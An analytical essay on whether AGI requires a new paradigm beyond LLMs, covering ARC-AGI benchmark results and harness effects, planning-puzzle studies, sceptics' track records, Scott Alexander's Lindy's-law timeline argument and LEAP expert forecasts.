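The formula makes low scores easy to misread. Romero took GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, but a system that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as a person would get about the same score. The human figure of 100% is also easy to misread, because it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

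| Version | What the solver does | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finds a rule from example grids; about 30 seconds for a person | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3 preview: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules at once; about 5 minutes | o3: 4% (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol: over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learns a game without instructions; up to about 20 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

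### Why does GPT-6 Astra have two scores?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the different harnesses used for the two scores. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between moves, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down and lost the rest of its reasoning. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

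OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game from scratch at every move, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness, and so the like-for-like comparison, is 62.7%. TNW also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score.

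The article's title is exaggerated, though. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, even though its games were easier, so much of Astra's success must come from the model. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike some hand-built harnesses. One of those raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

The 62.7% figure is the better measure of how far models have improved, but 99.9% seems fair for judging what the whole system can do, since human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

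Astra's efficiency was a bigger surprise. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't address whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, which matters because such training was the suspected weakness of the benchmark's two earlier versions.

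### Planning problems and the Tower of Hanoi

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that LLMs can't plan on their own. In Blocksworld, one of his group's tests, a model must give a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. A disguised version replaces terms such as "pick up" with unrelated words but leaves the logic unchanged, so it should be no harder for a system that really plans.

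Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary LLM solved about 63% of the plain problems, while none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of longer problems that needed at least 20 steps, all of which a conventional planning program solves almost instantly.

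A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered performance, but by less than before. Kambhampati's claim has held up reasonably well for the models he first tested but badly for their successors.

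Apple researchers made a similar argument in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero above a certain size. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size, even though they had tokens left.

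Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude, partly as a joke. He pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models lost marks for not solving them. He also argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles tested how much a model could write. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one.

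The arithmetic only partly supports Lawsen. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, that would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the Apple team allowed. But ten discs take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and models were already failing at that size.

Compounding errors could explain those failures, since even a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish ten discs only about 36% of the time. The study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but weak evidence of a limit on what reasoning models can learn. Giving a model a code interpreter, which is an incremental extension, largely avoids the problem.

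### Has progress hit a wall?

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He has since said it argued that scaling was not a law of the universe and would not solve the core problems. He also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and R&D World reports that it met considerable backlash at launch. His prediction was a good forecast of the public reaction but is much weaker evidence of a wall, because GPT-5 could handle far longer tasks than GPT-4.

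LeCun made a more specific prediction in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no amount of text would teach a machine that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. Chatbots were answering questions about this correctly within about a year. His broader argument about world models could still be right, but the example he chose to support it turned out to be wrong.

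Claims that AI progress would hit a wall have fared worst in mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao said that its hardest problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch later added an even harder set, Tier 4. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

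Epoch had corrected the problems in between, after finding errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

OpenAI has since moved beyond benchmarks to open problems in mathematics. *AI #189*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that the company's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500, with an average budget of three hours of computation per problem. Mathematicians will need time to check all the solutions, but the release is hard to reconcile with a general halt in progress.

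A narrower version of the claim, that pretraining alone would not bring general reasoning at any scale, has done much better. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the latest base LLMs, meaning models that don't reason at length before answering, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. By then the puzzles had been out for seven years and computing power had increased enormously. The foundation has an interest in its own benchmark, but this remains the sceptics' most successful prediction.

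### Dates for AGI

The boldest proponents have been wrong about when AGI would arrive. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would "probably" come the next year, or within two years. Both deadlines have passed. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast is specific enough to be clearly proven wrong, unlike Amodei's looser one from October 2024.

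Amodei also predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By October he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Most listeners had understood him to mean code in general, and there is no good evidence that AI was writing nearly that much of the world's software by then.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains many intermediate predictions. In early 2026 the project published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on track.

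If progress continued at that pace, the superhuman AI programmer that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive about a year later. The project assessed its own predictions, but an outsider might have reached the same conclusion. A one-year delay would be a small error compared with the decades between many experts' forecasts.

Some extrapolations have underestimated the pace of progress. In July 2026, when the best ARC-AGI-3 score Romero had seen was 7.8%, he noted that if the trend continued, AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, saturated it in about two months.

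Other forecasts may come true without settling the debate. At Astra's launch, Brockman said that it wasn't unreasonable to believe the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". But Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Without a fixed definition of AGI, nobody can say whether Brockman's forecast that it would arrive within a couple of years has come true.

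### What about agents?

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This was roughly right for programming, where tools such as Claude Code and Codex found a large market. *AI 2027* was more accurate about other work, since it predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

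Agents have since become much better, but they still have trouble with open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

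Two cases are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that is hardest to score automatically, which is where sceptics expect them to struggle.

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, covers a wider range of work. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

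On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI may soon succeed at the video-game task, although commercial games are far more complicated than the benchmark's. The bet also includes Nobel-level discoveries and books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, so Brundage can't win with the easier tasks alone.

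### Was it the change the sceptics had asked for?

Of the four degrees of change, o3 was an incremental extension, like other reasoning models. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, described o3 as the result of scaling up the reinforcement learning used for o1. Running the model 1,024 times on each puzzle was also an incremental extension.

Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them. That would make it similar to the program search he had recommended as the best path to AGI.

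Even if that guess was right, he saw two important differences. The o3 "programs" were written in ordinary language, so a computer couldn't run them to see whether they worked. The system also depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled. OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked, and McAleese's description gives little support to the idea of a search guided by a second model.

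Chollet and his critics could therefore both say that the result supported them. He had said that scaling alone would not be enough, and o3 needed something more. His critics could reply that OpenAI, which he had accused of delaying AGI, had succeeded by adding to an LLM. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues now compare the invention of reasoning models to that of the transformer. By that standard, AI has already had its paradigm shift, and the remaining disagreement with proponents of incremental progress is mostly about what to call the change.

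Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI has published little about it. OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which sounds like scaling and extension. The features that raised its score to 99.9% are also extensions, because they give the model a better memory of its own reasoning without changing how it learns.

Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, sees Astra as vindication. During the games, Astra wrote compact symbolic notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position and state, and used them to keep track of the rules and plan its moves. Marcus was delighted to find a symbolic world model in an OpenAI product, but he also wrote that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is, and that he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

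Marcus is right that explicit symbols helped. But the symbols were notes that the neural network both wrote and interpreted, and ARC Prize calls them an improvised shorthand rather than a full programming language. Marcus had recommended hybrids built from different parts. If symbols that an LLM invents for itself are enough, researchers can achieve what he wanted without a paradigm shift.

A separate experiment came closer to what both men had in mind. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, it built one program to find routes and others to handle combat and patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen, which overcomes the first of Chollet's two reservations about o3. The system is still an LLM with a tool, though, so it remains in the second degree.

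Researchers have also tried the more radical routes on the same puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network, which is the fourth degree. Their program scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a remarkably low cost, a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. That result supports hybrids, but it is only about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

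### When does a passed test refute a theory?

Each of these tests relied on the assumption that a system could pass only if it had the ability sceptics said was missing. When a system passes, either it has that ability or the assumption was wrong. For ARC-AGI-1, the assumption was at least partly wrong. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles and can do nothing else. High scores on that version by any system are therefore weak evidence of general intelligence.

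The more firmly a theory ruled out an LLM passing a test, the more a pass should count against it. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI needs a paradigm shift. They think an extended LLM had a 50% chance of passing some test by now if no shift is needed, but only a 5% chance if one is. When an LLM passes, their confidence should fall from 80% to about 29%. If they had said 40% instead of 5%, it should fall only to 76%. Few sceptics stated such numbers in advance, which makes it easy to claim afterwards that the test never mattered much.

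Chollet has a better record than most on this. He said before and after o3 that passing his test would not prove AGI. But when ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within six months. ARC Prize accepted it as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said Astra was not AGI, noting that the test's games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

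Chollet's test for AGI will be harder to maintain. In 2024 he wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, neither of which ordinary people find easy. If ARC Prize can no longer find easy tasks that AI fails, Chollet's criterion will be close to met, even if AI still fails harder benchmarks.

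The theory that AGI needs continual learning has hardly been tested. Sutton and Patel are concerned with learning that lasts for months or years, but people can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes, and nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that Astra's weights changed while it played. Patel has, however, made dated forecasts. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he put even odds on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

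## If a new paradigm is needed, is AGI far away?

Patel's timelines are fairly short for someone who thinks LLMs lack something basic. But someone can believe that AGI needs a new paradigm without believing that it is a long way off, and vice versa. People often conflate the two beliefs, although what has to change is a separate question from how long everything will take.

Amodei and Brockman expect AGI soon and without a new paradigm. LeCun thinks a new one is needed but has at times thought AGI might be less than a decade away. The more sceptical of RAND's "paradigm shift advocates" expect it to take much longer.

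It is harder to find anyone who thinks today's methods are enough but AGI is still far away. The nearest example is a panelist quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), who expected energy to be the main bottleneck. The panelist was explaining a forecast for 2030 and didn't say whether LLMs could reach AGI with enough energy. Someone who thought they could would still have reason to expect a long wait if energy was scarce.

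| | AGI within about ten years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| No new paradigm needed | Amodei, Brockman | Possibly forecasters who blame energy shortages |
| New paradigm needed | LeCun | RAND's more sceptical advocates of a shift |

### Scott Alexander's argument

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI could be close even if LLMs never become AGI. His argument has five steps:

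1. Only part of the paradigm has to be new, because AGI will probably share a fairly recent ancestor with LLMs.
2. Advances of the necessary size are common enough that the next one could come within a few years.
3. The search won't slow down much, because the number of researchers grows as the easy discoveries run out.
4. Once someone finds the new paradigm, companies can scale it up quickly with the computing power they already have.
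5. If LLMs stop improving, laboratories will try the alternatives they have lying around, and progress will resume from where it stopped.

He concludes that extrapolating the progress of LLMs is the best way to forecast AI, whether or not LLMs can go all the way.

The first step relies on a family tree of AI methods. Alexander's landmarks are neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and test-time compute (2024). He asks how far back the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI would be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun would place that ancestor just before the transformer. Marcus would combine deep learning with something from another branch.

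Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, since brains don't seem to learn by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. Alexander replied that both kinds of network consist of many connected nodes whose connections change in response to data, and that they belong in the same category, just as coal and nuclear plants are both power plants. His reply is a fair reason to expect AGI to use some kind of neural network, but a weaker reason to expect it to use deep learning, because the brain's learning method might be what matters.

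### Where do three years and nine years come from?

For the second step, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. The rule treats today as a random moment in the wait between two big advances. Suppose the last advance came *a* years ago. The next one will come within *t* years only if at least a/(a + t) of the wait is already over. Since today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait, the probability of that is:

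1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another advance as big is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. Deep learning is 16 years old on Alexander's list, so the chance of an advance as big as that is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16.

| The advance AGI needs is as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
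|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute | 2 years | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| The transformer | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Neural networks | About 70 years | 2049 | 2096 | 2236 |

The dates depend almost entirely on how big a change AGI needs, which the experts disagree about. They also disagree about how big some past changes were. One commenter called the transformer a clever improvement on earlier networks for processing text, not a new paradigm. If so, even a sceptic who thinks AGI needs only a replacement for the transformer can't use the transformer's age to estimate when the next paradigm will arrive.

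Alexander remarks that three to five years is about how long believers in LLMs expect AGI to take, but he is comparing the early end of one forecast with the middle of another. By his own rule, an advance as big as the transformer has a 50% chance of taking more than nine years and a 25% chance of taking more than 27. He thinks these waits are too long because AI research is growing unusually fast. Even so, his rule supports only the more modest claim that needing a new paradigm doesn't rule out AGI in the early 2030s, not his suggestion that it may cause no significant delay.

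### How well does the rule fit AI?

Lindy's law would have predicted badly at some points. In 2009, the latest landmark on Alexander's list was 42 years old, so the rule would have given even odds of waiting at least another 42 years for the next one, but deep learning arrived the next year. In 2018, the rule would have given even odds of another advance as big as the transformer within a year, and eight years later Alexander's list still doesn't have one.

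Defenders of the rule reply that it only has to be right on average, over many randomly chosen moments. But people tend to ask about AI paradigms when AI is in the news, which is often soon after a breakthrough. If so, less of the wait is over than the rule assumes, and its dates will tend to be too early.

Other commenters look instead at the gaps between advances. It took 43 years to get from networks with several layers to deep learning, so one commenter expected another advance as large to take 40 to 50 years. But that commenter's list of advances leaves out backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. Including it cuts the gap before deep learning to 24 years.

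One commenter suggested treating advances as random events with a steady average rate, so that a long wait doesn't make the next one any less likely. Alexander's list has two very large advances in the 59 years since 1967, deep learning and the transformer. At that rate, the chance of another is about 10% within three years and 26% within nine. Lindy's law gives roughly twice that chance for nine years. The estimates from the steady rate are probably too low, since far more people work on AI now than in 1967. The commenter thought it would be hard to justify an estimate of more than a decade or two.

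### What if the next advance isn't the right one?

A big advance in AI might not supply what AGI lacks. If the next one had a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, but only one in three such advances supplied what was missing, the chance that it would both arrive in time and be the right one would be about 17%. One commenter joked that new paradigms can easily save us if we are 20 to 100 of them away from AGI.

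AGI might also need more than one new paradigm. Sutton criticizes how current systems learn, while LeCun's criticism is partly about how they represent the world, and both could be right. Suppose AGI needs two advances, each as big as the transformer, and each has the waiting time that Lindy's law gives today.

| What AGI needs | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 9 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
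| One advance | 25% | 50% | 9 years |
| Two, if researchers look for both at once | 6% | 25% | 22 years |
| Two, if the second search starts after the first succeeds | 4% | 18% | 28 years |

The last row looks too pessimistic because researchers are already working on several ideas at once. The discovery may already have been made. Few people could have known in 2017 how important the transformer would become, and an existing proposal such as JEPA could turn out to be its successor. In that case, the remaining delay is the time it takes to develop the idea.

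### Could companies switch quickly?

ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to repeat. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a company could soon train a very large model with it.

A commenter replied that OpenAI was also doing research in those five years, and that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He thought the work would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computing power. Alexander's own list supports this objection, because it includes training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022. Adding two years for development would move Alexander's 25% mark for a transformer-sized advance from 2029 to 2031, and his 50% mark from 2035 to 2037.

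Existing computing power would also help some new paradigms more than others. Transformers suit today's chips because their training runs in parallel. A method that has to learn from one experience at a time might leave much of that hardware idle. One commenter suggested that AGI might need analogue computers, which would make most of today's data centres useless for it.

The fifth step, that laboratories will turn to alternatives once scaling stalls, holds only if they notice a stall. Sutskever expects scaling to keep bringing improvements while something important stays missing. If he is right, LLMs could keep making money for years, and their developers might have no clear reason to turn to alternatives.

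This might happen with continual learning. One commenter argued that companies that release a new model every few months have little reason to build one that learns on the job, because each customer would need a separate copy, and the copy's experience would be lost at the next upgrade. The commenter thought continual learning would become more attractive if scaling began to fail, which supports Alexander's expectation of a switch. DeepMind already divides its effort between scaling and innovation, without waiting for scaling to fail.

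One commenter predicted that a visible stall would cause a worldwide economic crash and a collapse in AI spending, which would leave less money for trying alternatives. Someone replied that scaling had seemed to stall briefly around 2024 without causing a crash, but agreed that a stall of several years would do damage. Another commenter expected a gradual slowdown of 6 to 12 months, because developers could keep improving an old base model while they looked for a better one.

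Even if the switch went smoothly, there is little reason to think a new paradigm would start exactly where LLMs stopped. It might need years to match them at writing software, or it might be much better from the start. One commenter found the second possibility frightening, because combining such a method with today's computing power could produce a sudden leap in capability.

### When do LEAP's forecasters expect AGI?

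LEAP's forecasts are a check on Alexander's dates. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of its first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. LEAP also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers chose experts whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited authors and staff at well-known companies and think tanks. They pay each expert $2,000 for a full year of surveys and award prizes for accuracy, although forecasts for 2050 can't be judged for a long time.

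As in other surveys, the people who agreed to take part differed from the full group invited. Murphy and colleagues report that 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and that only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18%. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

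- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is a much higher standard than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". A footnote in the same article gives yet another definition of AGI, comparing it with top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

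The experts and superforecasters on the panel both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the assumption. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. The question also depends on panellists agreeing that a system qualifies, which might take years.

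The dates are later than Alexander's, but readers can't tell from them what the experts are waiting for. One person might answer 2050 because they expect a new paradigm in the 2030s and slow development afterwards. Another might give the same answer because they expect LLMs to reach AGI gradually.

The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, so both groups expect roughly 20 years to pass between that milestone and AGI. They evidently think AGI requires much more than the ability to do longer software tasks, though the extra requirement could be breadth or lower cost as easily as a new paradigm.

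LEAP's record on near-term progress suggests its dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But that was only five of 15 problems, and success at programming puzzles is weak evidence of how soon researchers will discover a new learning method.

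### Do people who doubt the paradigm give later dates?

LEAP's written explanations should help answer this, but the published ones mostly concern progress by 2030. According to Murphy and colleagues, forecasters who expected slow progress often said that anything faster would need a "massive paradigm shift", which they thought unlikely in the near term. Others cited energy constraints, the cost of computing power or a shortage of good data. Many who gave low forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark doubted that longer reasoning could overcome the architecture's limits. People who expected rapid progress were more likely to mention the steady gains from scaling or the possibility that AI would improve itself.

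Doubts about the current paradigm therefore seem to go with slower forecasts, at least over five years. But this evidence is biased, because the analysts grouped people by their forecasts and then summarised the reasons each group gave. Someone who thought a new paradigm was necessary and would arrive in 2028 might have forecast rapid progress, and so wouldn't appear among the slow forecasters. To measure the connection, the analysts would have to group people by their view of the paradigm and compare their forecasts.

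The 2026 survey came closer because it also included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary doesn't give the answers. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* had urged the organisers to focus less on numerical forecasts and more on the causes of disagreement, which would be more useful on this subject.

One LEAP expert gave a wider range of dates because the necessary breakthroughs are so hard to predict. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who doesn't think LLMs will scale to superintelligence also has a wide range. He expects it in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it might take more or less time. Widening the range makes more sense than simply adding a decade, because an undiscovered idea could turn up next year or in 2070. Someone who trusts the current method can at least extrapolate from its progress.

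### Could AI find the new paradigm itself?

A sceptic can believe that LLMs will never be AGI and still expect them to help invent whatever replaces them. Astral Codex Ten includes this in the third step, predicting that research will grow even faster once AI systems contribute to it.

If AI doubled the speed of the search, the nine-year wait for an advance as big as the transformer would fall to four and a half years, and the 25% mark would fall to a year and a half. But the rough doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic was for well-defined tasks. Looking for a new paradigm is more open-ended, and agents have struggled with open-ended research.

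Some people think this weakness is fundamental. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten distinguished extending a known pattern from "hyperpolation", which means moving in a direction that the known examples don't contain. The commenter thinks LLMs are systematically bad at hyperpolation and that scaling won't fix it. Another commenter replied that people find it hard too, so the difficulty alone doesn't show whether the current paradigm is sufficient.

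AI might not need to come up with the decisive idea, though. People could propose new learning methods while agents write the code, run hundreds of small experiments and discard the failures. This would work best for ideas that can be tested in small models. It would help less with a method whose advantages appear only after months of learning on the job, because each test would also take months.

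There could also be fewer people to propose the ideas. One commenter worried that companies are replacing junior engineers with AI while the US government cuts science funding, so fewer people would be learning to do this kind of research just when scaling stopped working.

Which research AI speeds up also matters. Companies have an obvious reason to use AI first to improve the LLMs they already sell. If most of the gain goes to LLMs, AI could make the search for an alternative harder, because every improvement raises the standard a successor has to meet.
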